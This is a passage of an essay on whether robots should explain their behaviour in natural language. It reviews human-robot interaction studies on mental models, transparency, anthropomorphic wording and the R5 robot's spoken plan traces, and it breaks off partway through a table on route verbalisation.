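# Natural language as a channel for explaining machine behaviour: the arguments and the evidence from human-robot interaction

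## What does it mean to explain a machine's behaviour in words?

A robot that works near people can give them information about its behaviour in several ways. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Allspaw and colleagues, 2019) lists conversation, an ordinary screen, virtual reality, images projected onto the robot's surroundings, and movements of the robot's own head or arm. Natural language, meaning any language that people speak, such as English or Japanese, is one of these options. Whether it is a good option depends on what people end up believing about the robot. This is a question for human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots deal with each other.

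A visitor to a science museum sits beside a pen and watches a small tracked robot roll forward, stop, flash coloured lights, then back up and turn away. Nobody has told the visitor what the robot is for. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, put 55 adults in roughly this position at a science centre in Bristol, after showing a video of the same robot to 45 people, and asked what it was doing and why. The robot was looking for people. It flashed its lights to get whoever was in front of it to move, because a moving person keeps setting off its heat sensor, and it backed away when it came too close to an obstacle. Some people guessed more elaborate purposes, such as making a 3D map, aiming for a black spot in a picture, or perhaps getting ready to throw something into a bucket. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier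 report on the video experiment, attributes those guesses to viewers with degrees in science, engineering or mathematics, who had a live diagram of the robot's decisions in front of them.

The visitor is putting together a *mental model* on the bench, a working idea of how a machine behaves that a person uses to predict it. Someone who has to build one with no training and no prior knowledge of the robot is called a *naive observer*, but even a naive observer starts with some assumptions. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) suggest that non-specialists often borrow a model from science fiction or assume that the robot has human-like motives. The robot's appearance can encourage such assumptions. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), participants wrote down the explanations they would expect from three household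 robots, and the more human-like the robot looked, the more those explanations referred to mental capacities. People who work around a robot may still not understand its behaviour. Wortham and Theodorou recount a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in an American hospital, where nurses kept asking, "Is the robot supposed to do this or did I do something wrong?"

*Transparency* is the degree to which people can find out what a machine is doing, why, and what it can and cannot do. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, found that researchers have also used the word more narrowly, for reports of how error-prone a system is, for alerts that a robot gives when it detects its own odd behaviour, and for the mere absence of deception. They point out that a robot may fail to detect its own misbehaviour and so give no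 alert. Under their own, higher standard, a user should be able to request an accurate account of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor readings and reliability, and of any unexpected events.

An *explanation* is information that answers a person's question about the machine's behaviour, usually a why-question. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) give the example of someone who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "I am going to get a carbonated drink from the pantry" describes the robot's current action but explains very little, because it leaves out how the drink will end up cold (the robot will add ice) and why the robot is going to the pantry. The reason for not bringing the refrigerated drink could be a cause, such as "Your younger brother drank it this morning", or a purpose, such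 as saving it for the user's trip later in the day. Han and colleagues similarly reserve "summarization" for a shortened description of the robot's activities and "explanation" for insight into the reasons.

The *channel* is the form in which the explanation reaches the person, such as speech, written text, a diagram, a projection or a gesture.

### Language, speech and dialogue

The phrase "a robot that talks" covers language, speech and dialogue, which are separate things. Language is a code made of words and a grammar for combining them. Speech is a medium in which the listener hears one word after another, and each is gone once said. Dialogue is an exchange in which the person can ask questions in return. A robot that displays a sentence on its screen is using language without speech, while a warning beep is sound but not language. A robot that announces its actions aloud but takes no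 questions uses language and speech but doesn't engage in dialogue. If a person could type questions to it and read the replies, that would be dialogue without speech.

Wortham and Theodorou distinguished several ways of explaining a robot's behaviour when they planned their experiments. They proposed written statements about what the robot's program was doing, a moving diagram of the same thing, and spoken statements, each coming from either the robot or a separate device. They separately considered letting people ask the robot questions.

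Separating the three matters because evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. *Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue* cites brain research in which the same frontal and temporal regions respond to language whether people hear it, read it or see it signed. So if people are especially good at language, an explanation can draw on that ability whether it is spoken or shown as text on a screen.

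*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares media by eight features: whether the two parties share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, can send at the same time, keep their turns in order, can go back over a message, and can revise one before sending it. Face-to-face talk has the first six, and a letter has only the last two. An answering machine is audible and lets the listener go back over the message, so only live speech is fleeting, and a robot with a replay button would avoid this problem. Clark and Brennan also think that listening is generally easier than reading, but that complicated instructions and abstract arguments may be easier to read, an exception that matters for robots.

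Some objections to speech are really objections to putting every small decision into a sentence, whether spoken or written. Theodorou and colleagues note that a robot's program may call on its parts thousands of times a minute, and that a system with only audio output would struggle to convey so much. That is true, but a text log scrolling past at the same speed would be just as hard to follow. They favour a diagram whose elements blink as the program calls them, which avoids the problem because it uses no sentences.

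Dialogue can supply evidence that the listener has understood, which neither words nor sound can supply. Clark and Brennan describe a conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she say no. On their account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until that exchange was over. A contribution to a conversation requires a presentation by the speaker and then evidence from the listener that the message was understood. The pair continue until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose, a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. A robot that narrates to the room makes only the presentation. *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017) proposes such a robot for places where a visual display is impractical.

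A person within earshot of such a robot is much like someone overhearing a conversation. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* cites earlier work in which people who took part in a conversation understood it better than people who only overheard it. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (2024) adds that overhearers are often busy with something else, and that speakers do not adjust what they say to help them. Wortham and Theodorou cite a finding that people can build common ground with a robot through interactive dialogue. That finding therefore supports robots that answer questions, but it is little evidence about robots that only announce things.

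Computing and the person's time are also weaker objections to short spoken explanations than they were to dialogue. Wortham and colleagues argued in 2017 that dialogue was unsuitable in some circumstances because of the computing it required and the "cognitive and temporal costs" to the person. Computing is less of an obstacle now that researchers use language models to produce a robot's explanations, as in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026). The person's time is still as scarce, but a robot that speaks one short sentence and expects no reply takes up much less of it than a conversation would.

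### What a good channel would have to do

The right content for an explanation depends on who is asking. Han and colleagues imagine a robot arm that fails to pick something up. An expert operator should hear "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found", which means that the software found no set of joint angles that would put the hand where it needed to be. A bystander should hear "I could not reach the object." Both sentences are accurate, but neither would suit the other listener. Theodorou and colleagues cite work by Tullio and others in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered information about sensors, though they could grasp basic ideas about machine learning. The amount of explanation also matters, and Sakai and Nagai expect that a robot that explained all of its actions would overwhelm its user with detail.

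The person also has to understand the channel without training. Our museum visitor has a few minutes and no manual. A colour code for the lights might be precise but useless to somebody who has never seen the key. Ordinary language looks strongest on this requirement, although a sentence that uses a term like "inverse kinematics" can need training too.

Explanations in words also require the listener's attention, so they could work well for someone sitting in a museum but be a nuisance to someone carrying a stretcher. Sakai and Nagai contrast a household, where a robot and its owner usually have time for explanations, with a disaster response, where there may be no time for any.

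Finally, the person should come away with a true picture, and there is something close to an official standard for this. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) republishes five rules that came out of a 2010 meeting of Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and its arts and humanities counterpart. The fourth rule forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". In the commentary's example, once a family has grown attached to a robot toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge for meeting them. The drafters found this rule the hardest to word. They accepted that a robot may sometimes give an impression of real intelligence, provided that anyone who deals with it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is. All five rules are guidance for designers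 and users and have no legal force, though a British standard on the ethical design of robots has since incorporated them.

Theodorou and colleagues observe that online documentation might be enough to satisfy the rule, which would leave users to find the documentation and make sense of it. Full transparency may also be undesirable in some settings. Wortham and Theodorou suggest that a companion robot might comfort people less if they could see how it worked, though they present this as an untested hypothesis. The plain-language version of the rule also warns against exploiting "the illusion of emotions and intent", and a robot that explains itself by saying "I wanted to help" may strengthen that illusion in a way that a wiring diagram would not.

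### Four ways to measure the result

After giving people an explanation, researchers can ask them to describe the machine and check the description against the facts. They can also ask people to predict what the machine will do in a new case, or to say whether they feel they understand it or how much they trust it. Only the description and the prediction show whether people understand the machine, because they have right answers that do not depend on the person's opinion.

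Wortham and colleagues measured *mental model accuracy* by scoring participants' written answers about a robot. One researcher, who did not know which participants had seen the diagram, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it matched the robot's actual program, for a total between 0 and 6. Marking of this kind is harder than it looks. The researchers had to drop the question "Why does robot stop?" from the video scores. They meant the long pauses in which the robot shut down to save its battery, but only one person read it that way, and some thought it referred to the short pauses in which the robot scanned its surroundings.

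Prediction tests can assess an explanation without anyone having to grade its text. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), people watched clips of a robot talking with two others and rated the accompanying explanations. A separate task tested whether the explanations helped them infer the robot's behaviour.

A wrong account of a robot can also produce correct predictions. A visitor who decides that the Bristol robot is afraid of walls will correctly predict that it turns away from them, but will score nothing for the account. Wortham and colleagues accept such cases in the 2016 report, on the grounds that a model of another mind need not be entirely accurate as long as it predicts behaviour. But a wrong account can lead to wrong predictions when the situation changes. The robot's program lets it go to sleep only when it is close to an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it in the middle of the floor, whereas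 a visitor who thinks it fears walls would expect it to sleep away from them.

People's sense that they understand a machine is easy to measure, but it matches their actual understanding only some of the time. In the video experiment, the diagram raised the average accuracy score from 1.86 to 3.39, but the share of viewers who said they understood the robot's objective rose only from 68 to 74 per cent. In the museum, both rose substantially, accuracy from 1.89 to 3.52 and felt understanding from 50 to 89 per cent. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared people's ratings of explanations with their success at predicting an AI system's decisions. The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with successful prediction (0.24 at most). The correlation with prediction appeared only when the explanations were entirely correct and was close to zero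 when they were 85 per cent correct, so people's ratings were least informative when a warning would have been useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that users were satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful.

However, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that programmers who had worked with AI tools could generally predict how well they would do on questions about their own code. One plausible reason is that programmers already know what it takes to understand code, whereas the participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* were learning about Social Security, which they had no experience of. A naive observer of a robot is much more like the Social Security novices. The order of the questions may also matter. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which compared text, graphs and no explanation for a system that makes recommendations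 to groups, asked people how well they understood both before and after a six-question test, and used the later answer in its analysis.

Trust is even further from understanding. The 2026 study of an assistive robot compared three designs of explanation using questionnaires on trust and satisfaction. Participants rated the robot as more dependable with one design than with another, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (the p-value rose from 0.047 to 0.134). Even a significant difference would have measured approval rather than understanding. More trust is also not always better, because people who are unaware that a robot is faulty would still rate it highly. Theodorou and colleagues describe patients who keep relying on a health-care robot after it malfunctions because nothing has alerted them to the fault.

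### Why robots are a useful test

With a robot, people can see the behaviour that needs explaining. Everyone around the pen in Bristol saw the robot stop and turn. People who meet robots are often busy with something else, so these encounters test how much attention a channel demands as well as how clear it is. They also may not have expected to meet a robot, which is why Wortham and colleagues chose to study unplanned encounters.

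The biggest advantage of the Bristol robot is that the right answer can be known. The robot ran on six goals in order of priority, each triggered by a set condition, so the marker could check answers against them. This is much harder with a robot controlled by a large neural network. Sakai and Nagai remark that an agent trained by trial and error to collect rewards can often explain only that an action should maximise its total reward. Even if this is true, it would not help the visitor on the bench. But the Bristol robot is very simple, and a handful of spoken phrases that can cover six goals may not be enough for a robot with thousands of learned habits.

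## Does the fact that humans evolved to use language make it the right channel?

Part of the case for talking robots comes from biology. Every human society has language, children pick it up without lessons, and no other animal has anything quite like it. If people are this well suited to language, it seems wasteful to make them learn a colour code or a diagram before they can understand a robot. In steps, the argument runs like this:

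1. Humans are adapted to produce and understand language.
2. People find it easy to do what they are adapted to do.
3. A channel that people find easy is well suited to making a machine transparent.
4. Therefore machines should explain themselves in language.

Writers on robots tend to assume parts of this argument without stating them. Wortham and Rogers made their robot mutter because there was no usable display, a practical reason that doesn't depend on how language evolved. In *Communication*, a book chapter about signalling in nature and engineering, Wortham and Bryson call language an "exceptional capacity", which is close to the first premise. But they also stress how much natural systems coordinate with minimal signals, which hardly favours whole sentences. A World Economic Forum article (2016) imagines a robot butler that reports what is going on in its brain by "showing you or talking",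 with no preference between the two.

The claim that language is natural appears more plainly in popular writing. Marquart (2016), describing Manuela Veloso's indoor service robots at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it "obviously more natural" for a human to use plain language than a string of code, and adds that people will need to converse with robots as well as give them orders. A column at the Visual Thesaurus says that language "comes naturally to us". It also reports a point made by Claire Bonial, a computational linguist at the US Army Research Laboratory, that people who need to talk to robots are often in combat or rescue work, where being limited to a small set of learned commands would be a handicap. But Marquart's remark about code and Bonial's point both concern people talking to robots. Language may make a robot easier to address without making the robot's explanations easier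 to understand. The four steps are therefore a reconstruction of a common assumption, and none of these writers commits to all of them.

### Did the brain adapt to language, or language to the brain?

Pinker and Bloom's *Natural Language and Natural Selection* (1990) is the classic defence of the first premise. They see grammar as a complex system whose parts work together to turn a thought about who did what to whom into a string of sounds that a listener can turn back into the thought. Natural selection is the only process known to produce organs of that complexity, such as the eye, so they conclude that it produced the capacity for language too. They were arguing against Noam Chomsky and Stephen Jay Gould, who had suggested that language might be a by-product of other changes in the brain.

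*Language as Shaped by the Brain* (Christiansen and Chater, 2008) argues that languages adapted to the human brain, not the reverse. Languages change within centuries and genes change much more slowly, so the arbitrary rules of any grammar would have changed too quickly for natural selection to adapt the brain to them. But a language survives only if children can learn it. Each generation drops some of the forms that are hard to learn or process, and over a long enough time the language comes to fit brains that existed before it.

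The two sides may be partly answering different questions. *A Précis of 'Speaking our Minds'*, a summary of a book by the cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips, points out that "language evolution" can mean either how humans evolved to communicate as they do or how languages change culturally. Someone could consistently explain communication by biology and grammar by culture.

It doesn't much matter to a robot designer which theory is right, because language and people fit each other either way. The designer needs only a weaker claim, that the adults around the robot are fluent in the language it uses. If both theories were false, and language were a cultural invention that people learned slowly, like chess, the museum visitor in Bristol would still understand "I am looking for people." A visitor who spoke only Portuguese would understand nothing even if both theories were true, because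 the evolved capacity that everyone in the room shares doesn't supply fluency in a particular language.

Whether the argument rests on evolution or on fluency affects how a robot should give its explanations. Writing is only about five thousand years old, most people could not read until the last couple of centuries, and children need years of teaching to learn. Nobody seriously thinks humans have an adaptation for reading. The evolutionary version of the argument therefore favours speech, and arguably sign language, which deaf children acquire from signing parents without lessons, but gives hardly any support to text on a screen. The fluency version supports speech and text equally for people who read well. It also allows for Clark and Brennan's exception, that complicated material may be easier to read than to hear.

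The argument from fluency is weaker when people have become fluent in other codes. A warehouse worker who has spent two years beside the same robots may read their coloured lights as quickly as a sentence. Ordinary language therefore has the largest advantage with people who are new to a robot. Wortham and his co-authors were studying such people, so the argument still applies to their work.

### Does easy mean suitable?

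The second premise is weak as it stands, because being adapted to something is at best weak evidence that it will come easily. Childbirth is about as thoroughly evolved as anything humans do, yet it is difficult. Practised readers can hardly look at a word without reading it, even though humans did not evolve to read.

A bigger problem is that the argument also supports other channels. People evolved to see long before they evolved to use language, and they are good at following a pointing finger or noticing where somebody is looking. The same premises would therefore imply that robots should explain themselves with pictures or by turning their heads. To show that language is the right channel, and not just one of several decent ones, a defender has to show that it is easier than the alternatives for the particular thing the robot needs to communicate. This is an empirical question about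 robots and listeners, which evolutionary history can't answer.

It is also somewhat unclear which uses of language are easy. In *Why Is Conversation So Easy?*, Garrod and Pickering (2004) observe that almost everybody can chat, while giving or following a lecture is hard work. This is puzzling because conversation would be expected to be harder than listening to a speech. People in conversation use fragments, can't plan far ahead, and have to switch constantly between listening and speaking while working out when it is their turn.

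Garrod and Pickering's explanation is that partners in a conversation *align*. If one person says "couch", the other becomes more likely to say "couch" than "sofa". The same happens with sentence structure, and alignment at one level encourages alignment at others, until the two people have much the same picture of what they are discussing. Garrod and Pickering think most of this happens automatically, without either person reasoning about what the other knows. Each speaker has less to work out because their partner has just used many of the words and structures they need next. They conclude that humans are "designed" for dialogue rather than monologue.

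This is awkward for a robot that only announces things, since the listener can't get it to use a more familiar word or adopt a phrase. People can still understand short monologues, such as station announcements. But the designer of a narrating robot can't count on the ease of conversation, which depends on this back-and-forth.

### Moore's objection: people and robots have too little in common

Even a robot that converses may not get the full benefit. The speech researcher Roger Moore has argued for years that "natural" is the wrong word for talking with machines. In *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022), he writes that language is a uniquely human behaviour and so is "only 'natural' in a human-human context".

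*Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (Moore, 2016) gives a fuller version of this argument. Moore starts from the view, taken from Scott-Phillips among others, that language rests on two abilities that evolved together. One is ostensive-inferential communication, in which a speaker shows that they mean to communicate something and the listener works out what it is. The other is recursive mind-reading, in which I think about what you think about what I think. Both are much easier between members of the same species, because each can use their own body and experience as a guide to the other's. Moore calls these shared starting points *priors*, the expectations someone brings to a situation before any evidence arrives. A robot lacks most of them. Moore argues that full language can't emerge if a robot replaces one of the two people, and that there may be no such thing as half a language.

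Moore uses this to explain a pattern in how people use speech systems, the "habitability gap". As a system becomes more flexible, it gets easier to use until users no longer know what they can say to it, at which point usability collapses. Moore cites a survey in which only 13 per cent of respondents used a voice assistant such as Siri every day, while 46 per cent had tried one once and given up. The 2022 paper also compares how much speech children and machines learn from. A ten-year-old has heard around ten thousand hours of speech, while speech recognisers learned from hundreds of thousands or millions of hours. Moore takes this as a sign that machines are missing something children start with.

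In 2016 Moore thought it might be impossible to build a machine that could hold a sustained and productive conversation with a person, outside narrow fields with experienced users, and compared the attempt to building a vehicle that travels faster than light. People now have long and useful conversations with language models about almost anything, which counts against this strongest form of the claim. One likely reason is that these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and so picked up many human expectations without a human body or childhood. The survey provides little evidence about such systems, and in any case its respondents gave inaccuracy and lack of privacy as their main reasons for quitting, neither of which requires a theory about priors to explain. Moore appears to be still pursuing the question, as a University of Sheffield page lists an invited talk for spring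 2026 on whether there are limits on how people converse with machines.

Moore offers defenders of talking robots some other replies. Adults talk successfully with small children, and native speakers with foreigners, by adjusting their pronunciation, words and grammar according to how well the conversation is going. Dogs share far fewer priors with us than any child does, but Moore describes spoken interaction between people and dogs as very productive, if one-sided and limited. Apes, our much closer relatives, don't seem to understand pointing, which suggests that being similar to humans matters less than having the right communicative skill. But because the person does most of the talking, the dog example is good evidence that a robot could follow spoken instructions and poor evidence that it could explain itself.

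van Duijn (2016), in *The lazy mindreader*, offers a different way out. Van Duijn argues that reflecting on layers of intentions, of the "A thinks that B intends" sort, is the exception in communication and not the default. If so, most exchanges between two people don't use the recursive mind-reading that the robot lacks, and its absence would do less damage than Moore supposes. This fits well with Garrod and Pickering's view that alignment is mostly automatic.

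*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence of how people adapt to a talking machine. The analysis covered 56 of the Irish participants who played a naming game with a speech agent. Players had to name a target, such as a bone, in a grid of drawings. Sometimes both partners could see a second, larger bone, so it helped to say "the small bone". At other times only the player could see the larger bone, so "small" gave the agent no useful information. If people were tailoring their words carefully to the machine's point of view, they should have said "small" in the first case and mostly dropped it in the second.

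Players said it in both cases. Compared with grids that had no second bone, the log-odds of saying it rose by an estimated 9.58 when both partners could see the second bone and 8.89 when only the player could. Both increases are very large, and the gap between them was 0.68, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 1.39. So people made a small allowance for what the machine could see and otherwise spoke from their own viewpoint. Jacka and colleagues note that people often do the same with each other, so the result doesn't clearly support Moore. The game also tested how people speak to a machine, whereas explanations depend on how people understand what the machine says.

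The defender's best reply is that an explanation can be much simpler than a conversation. A robot can say "I could not reach the object" without having a theory of anyone's mind. I think this is mostly right, in that listeners will understand the words, but they will also assume that the speaker had some reason for saying them now. If a robot announces "I am avoiding the wall" every time it turns, a bystander may wonder whether something is wrong with the wall. Moore makes a related complaint, that researchers have no good theory of when a machine should say something and, in a group, to whom.

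Moore's practical advice also holds up better than the claim about impossibility. The advice is that a robot's looks, voice and behaviour should match, with its weakest ability setting the level for the rest. Moore would therefore give a robot a robotic voice, because a natural human one leads users to expect abilities the robot lacks. The naming game gives this only mixed support. Players rated the fluent agent as less competent and dependable after the game than before, while their ratings of an agent that said "uh" and "um" held steady. Hesitation is very human, so Moore's view might predict that it would backfire, although players did not rate the hesitant agent as significantly more human-like.

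Language models make the mismatch easier to create. A designer can now add fluent, general-purpose conversation to a machine like the Bristol robot, which has six goals and a heat sensor. The robot would then sound more capable to a visitor than it is.

### Words come with a human mind attached

The most serious objection accepts that humans evolved to understand each other, but holds that this ability may be unreliable when applied to machines. Wortham and colleagues point out that it developed among humans and other animals, and so may rest on assumptions that artificial intelligence doesn't satisfy. They conclude that designers have a duty to make machines transparent, because people's instincts will mislead them. They also cite an experiment by Kamewari and others in which babies of six and a half months attributed goals to a moving humanoid robot. Babies that young are unlikely to have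 learned this from their culture, and giving people written information about the tendency probably won't correct it.

Ordinary vocabulary carries these assumptions. People can say that a car "doesn't want to start" without misleading anyone, because everyone knows roughly what a car is. Someone new to a robot lacks that knowledge. To them, "I want to find people" could describe a machine that backs away from obstacles and flashes its lights at anything warm, or one that feels lonely. Christiansen and Chater's theory suggests why the vocabulary is like this. If languages keep whatever suits the things people need to say to each other, they will have plenty of short words for wishes and fears. Until recently, nobody needed a short word for a motor's current crossing a threshold, which is what makes the Bristol robot stop and signal for help.

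There is evidence that people expect robots to use this mental vocabulary. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* describes an online experiment by Hana Kopecka and Jose Such with 180 people in the United Kingdom, 60 for each of three robots. The robots came from a database that scores human-likeness out of 100. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a gripper arm, scored 9.85. Nao, a small humanoid, scored 45.92, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scored 96.95. Each participant saw a picture of one robot and read that it was an autonomous household helper. For each of ten chores, drawn at random from a list of 26, they wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give.

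This produced 1,800 explanations. The researchers sorted them by whether they implied a mental capacity, such as thinking, perceiving or desiring, or referred to something more mechanical, such as a program, a sensor or an instruction. The mental kind made up 64 per cent for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. The correlation between human-likeness and mental explanations was statistically significant but weak (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018). References to the robot's sensors or scanning were most common for the Toyota robot. People also expected fewer mentions of a user's instructions from the more human-like robots, perhaps because they were less comfortable thinking of Nadine as a tool. Only four explanations mentioned feelings.

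The 64 per cent is more striking than the rise to 74, because it means participants explained even a wheeled machine with a gripper mostly in terms that imply a mind. But the number depends heavily on a broad definition of "mental", which would cover sentences that could appear in a thermostat's manual. "The fridge was empty" counted because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it states a goal, even without the word "want". Describing the robots as autonomous may also have raised the numbers, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not correct their results for the many comparisons they made, and because they used only one robot at each level, some other feature of Nadine could explain part of the difference. Participants also wrote down what they expected to hear, which may not be what they would prefer or find useful.

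The experiment also can't show that words are to blame, because everyone in it used words. Testing that would require giving people the same information in another form, and the Bristol work comes close. Adding a diagram of the robot's decisions to the video, with no voice involved, raised the share of viewers who said the robot was "thinking" from 36 to 65 per cent. (In the museum the rise was only from 46 to 56 per cent, and not significant.) A diagram can apparently encourage people to see a mind as well. But the boxes in that diagram had labels, including "Sleep" for what is only a timed shutdown. So even the silent display used human language, and it would be hard to design one that strangers could follow without it.

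Appearance alone can shift people's impressions too. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, reports that a simple bee-like cover made a robot seem more intelligent and likeable than a very similar machine without one, although the two behaved almost identically. People would still tend to see a robot as a creature even if it did not use words.

A designer who takes the objection seriously can therefore keep using natural language but change the wording. For example, a robot can say "My sensor detected heat" instead of "I saw someone." Kopecka and Such suggest using less mental language where people are likely to overrate a robot. This has limits, because verbs such as "look for" and "avoid" also suggest an agent with aims, and a robot that never used such verbs would be tiresome to listen to. But designers can still largely choose how strongly a sentence suggests a mind.

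Reduced to an argument from fluency, the argument from evolution supports a presumption in favour of language. If strangers need to understand a robot without training, and have some attention to spare for listening, ordinary words are a sensible first choice. But the presumption covers only whether people will understand the sentence. The Bristol robot, for example, could explain its shutdowns by saying, "I'm tired, so I'm going to have a nap," or, "I switch off now and then to save my battery, but only beside an obstacle, so that nobody trips over me." A visitor would understand either one immediately. The first would wrongly lead them to expect more naps after a busy morning, because the urge to shut down builds up with time, not effort. The ease of understanding the sentence would not warn them of the mistake, and Wortham suspects that talking robots may deceive us more easily than silent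 ones.

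## How does a robot turn its internal state into sentences?

A listener can't tell from the words alone whether "I'm tired" or "I switch off to save my battery" is the true account of the Bristol robot's shutdowns. To find out, someone would have to look at how the robot produces its sentences. A programmer may have tied a phrase to one part of the program, so that the robot speaks it whenever that part runs, or separate software may monitor the robot and generate a plausible explanation. The difference matters for *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation reports what caused the behaviour. A clear explanation isn't necessarily faithful, and a faithful one, such as the message about inverse kinematics, could still baffle a bystander.

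### Speaking a plan aloud as it runs

The Bristol robot is called R5, after its Rover 5 tracked base. A hobbyist circuit board with 8 kilobytes of working memory controls it. R5 picks its next action moment by moment from a *reactive plan*, a ranked set of goals with trigger conditions. Early robots built a model of the world and worked out a complete plan before moving, so their plans were out of date whenever things changed quickly. *Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019) describes R5's planner, which generally went through the reactive plan eight times a second in the paper's experiments.

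Each goal is a *drive*, and the planner gives control to the highest-ranked drive whose conditions hold. Wortham and colleagues list six, from the top:

1. **Sleep** is the battery-saving shutdown. Its priority starts very low and climbs steadily, so it reaches the top of the ranking only after a while. It needs an obstacle nearby, and it has to wait while R5 is checking for a person.
2. **Protect Motors** starts when the motors draw too much current, for instance because the robot has jammed. R5 stops, signals for help and waits.
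3. **Moving So Look** starts when the robot is moving but its head isn't scanning for obstacles.
4. **Detect Human** needs three things at once: R5 has travelled far enough since it last confirmed a person, there is something close ahead, and its heat sensor responds. R5 then moves about and flashes its lights.
5. **Emergency Avoid** starts when infrared sensors on the robot's corners pick up a reflection. R5 reverses a little and turns towards whichever side looks clearer.
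6. **Roam** runs whenever the robot is awake. It steers around obstacles and slows down near them.

Because Detect Human outranks Emergency Avoid, R5 may start flashing its lights at a warm obstacle instead of backing away, as it would from a cold one.

As the planner runs, it sends out a stream of status events, which Wortham calls a "transparency feed". It can report that a part of the plan has started, succeeded, failed or hit an error, or that it is still in progress, and it also reports sensor checks. To save memory, R5 refers to the parts by number. It sends the reports over wifi to a computer, which replaces the numbers with the designer's names for the parts. The diagram in the museum used this feed, and a voice can use it too. *Vocalisation* means that a robot says aloud which part of its plan it is executing, while it is executing it. The simplest version needs only a list that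 pairs events with phrases.

The table shows an invented thirteen-second trace in which R5 crosses its pen, gets too close to a bucket, backs off and then comes across a researcher. The phrases are not R5's own. The trace has one report for each pass through the plan, although the real planner can send many more.

| Time (seconds) | Status event | Illustrative phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | Roam starts | "I am exploring." |
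| 0.125 | Moving So Look succeeds: the head is now scanning | "I am looking where I'm going." |
| 0.250 to 3.875 | Roam in progress (30 reports) | none |
| 4.000 | Emergency Avoid starts: a corner sensor picks up a reflection | "Something is too close, so I am backing away." |
| 4.125 to 5.875 | Emergency Avoid in progress (15 reports) | none |
| 6.000 | Emergency Avoid succeeds | none |
| 6.125 | Roam starts | "I am exploring again." |
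| 6.250 to 8.875 | Roam in progress (22 reports) | none |
| 9.000 | Detect Human starts: something ahead is warm | "There may be a person here." |
| 9.125 to 12.875 | Detect Human in progress (31 reports) | none |
| 13.000 | Detect Human succeeds | "I have found a person." |

If R5 spoke a phrase for each of its 105 reports, at a second and a half per phrase, it would talk for more than two and a half minutes. It would still be repeating "I am exploring" from the first four seconds long after it had found the researcher.

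Having the robot speak only when something changes cuts the 105 phrases to six. This works less well when R5 is stuck in a corner and switches between Emergency Avoid and Roam every couple of seconds, because each switch is a change. The designer could stop the robot from repeating a phrase within, say, ten seconds, but then R5 would go quiet while it was stuck, when a bystander might most want to know what was wrong.

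Even six phrases are hard for R5 to fit in. The second is due an eighth of a second after the first, before R5 has finished its first word. "Something is too close, so I am backing away" takes about three seconds to say, but backing away takes two, so R5 is already driving forward again by the end of the sentence. It could save the next phrase for later and fall further behind, drop it and leave a gap in the account, or cut itself off, which would keep it up to date but sound broken. Short phrases help, and so does the past tense, since "I backed away from something" stays true however late R5 says it.

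Apart from this delay, vocalisation ties the robot's words very closely to the cause of its behaviour. The planner reports a drive because it is running that drive, so R5 can't announce Emergency Avoid unless Emergency Avoid took control. The same reports helped Wortham and colleagues diagnose a fault they couldn't easily reproduce, in which R5 sometimes drove into obstacles it should have avoided. When they watched the robot and its live trace together, they quickly found that two drives were interfering with each other. The trace correctly showed what the robot was doing, even though the robot's designers had misunderstood their own plan.

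The wording is the weak point, because a person has to choose it and can overstate what the robot has detected. Detect Human succeeds when something warm keeps setting off the heat sensor, which could be an animal, so "Something warm is moving in front of me" would be closer to the evidence than "I have found a person". Vocalisation is also poor at explaining why the robot didn't act. If R5 ignores a visitor because it met somebody else a moment ago and hasn't travelled far enough since, Detect Human never starts, so the visitor hears no explanation. Wortham and Rogers nonetheless found in their first experiments that vocalisation improved people's understanding of R5.

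### Describing a route or a plan

*Verbalisation* turns a robot's plan, route or log into spoken or written sentences. The robot can do this before or after it acts, so the sentences don't have to keep pace with its movements. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) presents a method for a Carnegie Mellon service robot that takes visitors to meetings and carries things between offices. The robot's map stores each place as a pair of coordinates with a building and a floor, and a route is a chain of straight lines between turning points. The simplest narration lists the distances and turns, beginning "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". This is accurate but not much use to someone who only wants to know whether the robot passed the kitchen.

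Rosenthal and colleagues therefore let the user choose a setting for each of three features:

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Abstraction: the vocabulary | Level 1: map coordinates. Level 2: angles, distances and times. Level 3: left turns, right turns and straight stretches. Level 4: named places, such as rooms and corridors. |
| Locality: which part of the route | The whole route, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark. |
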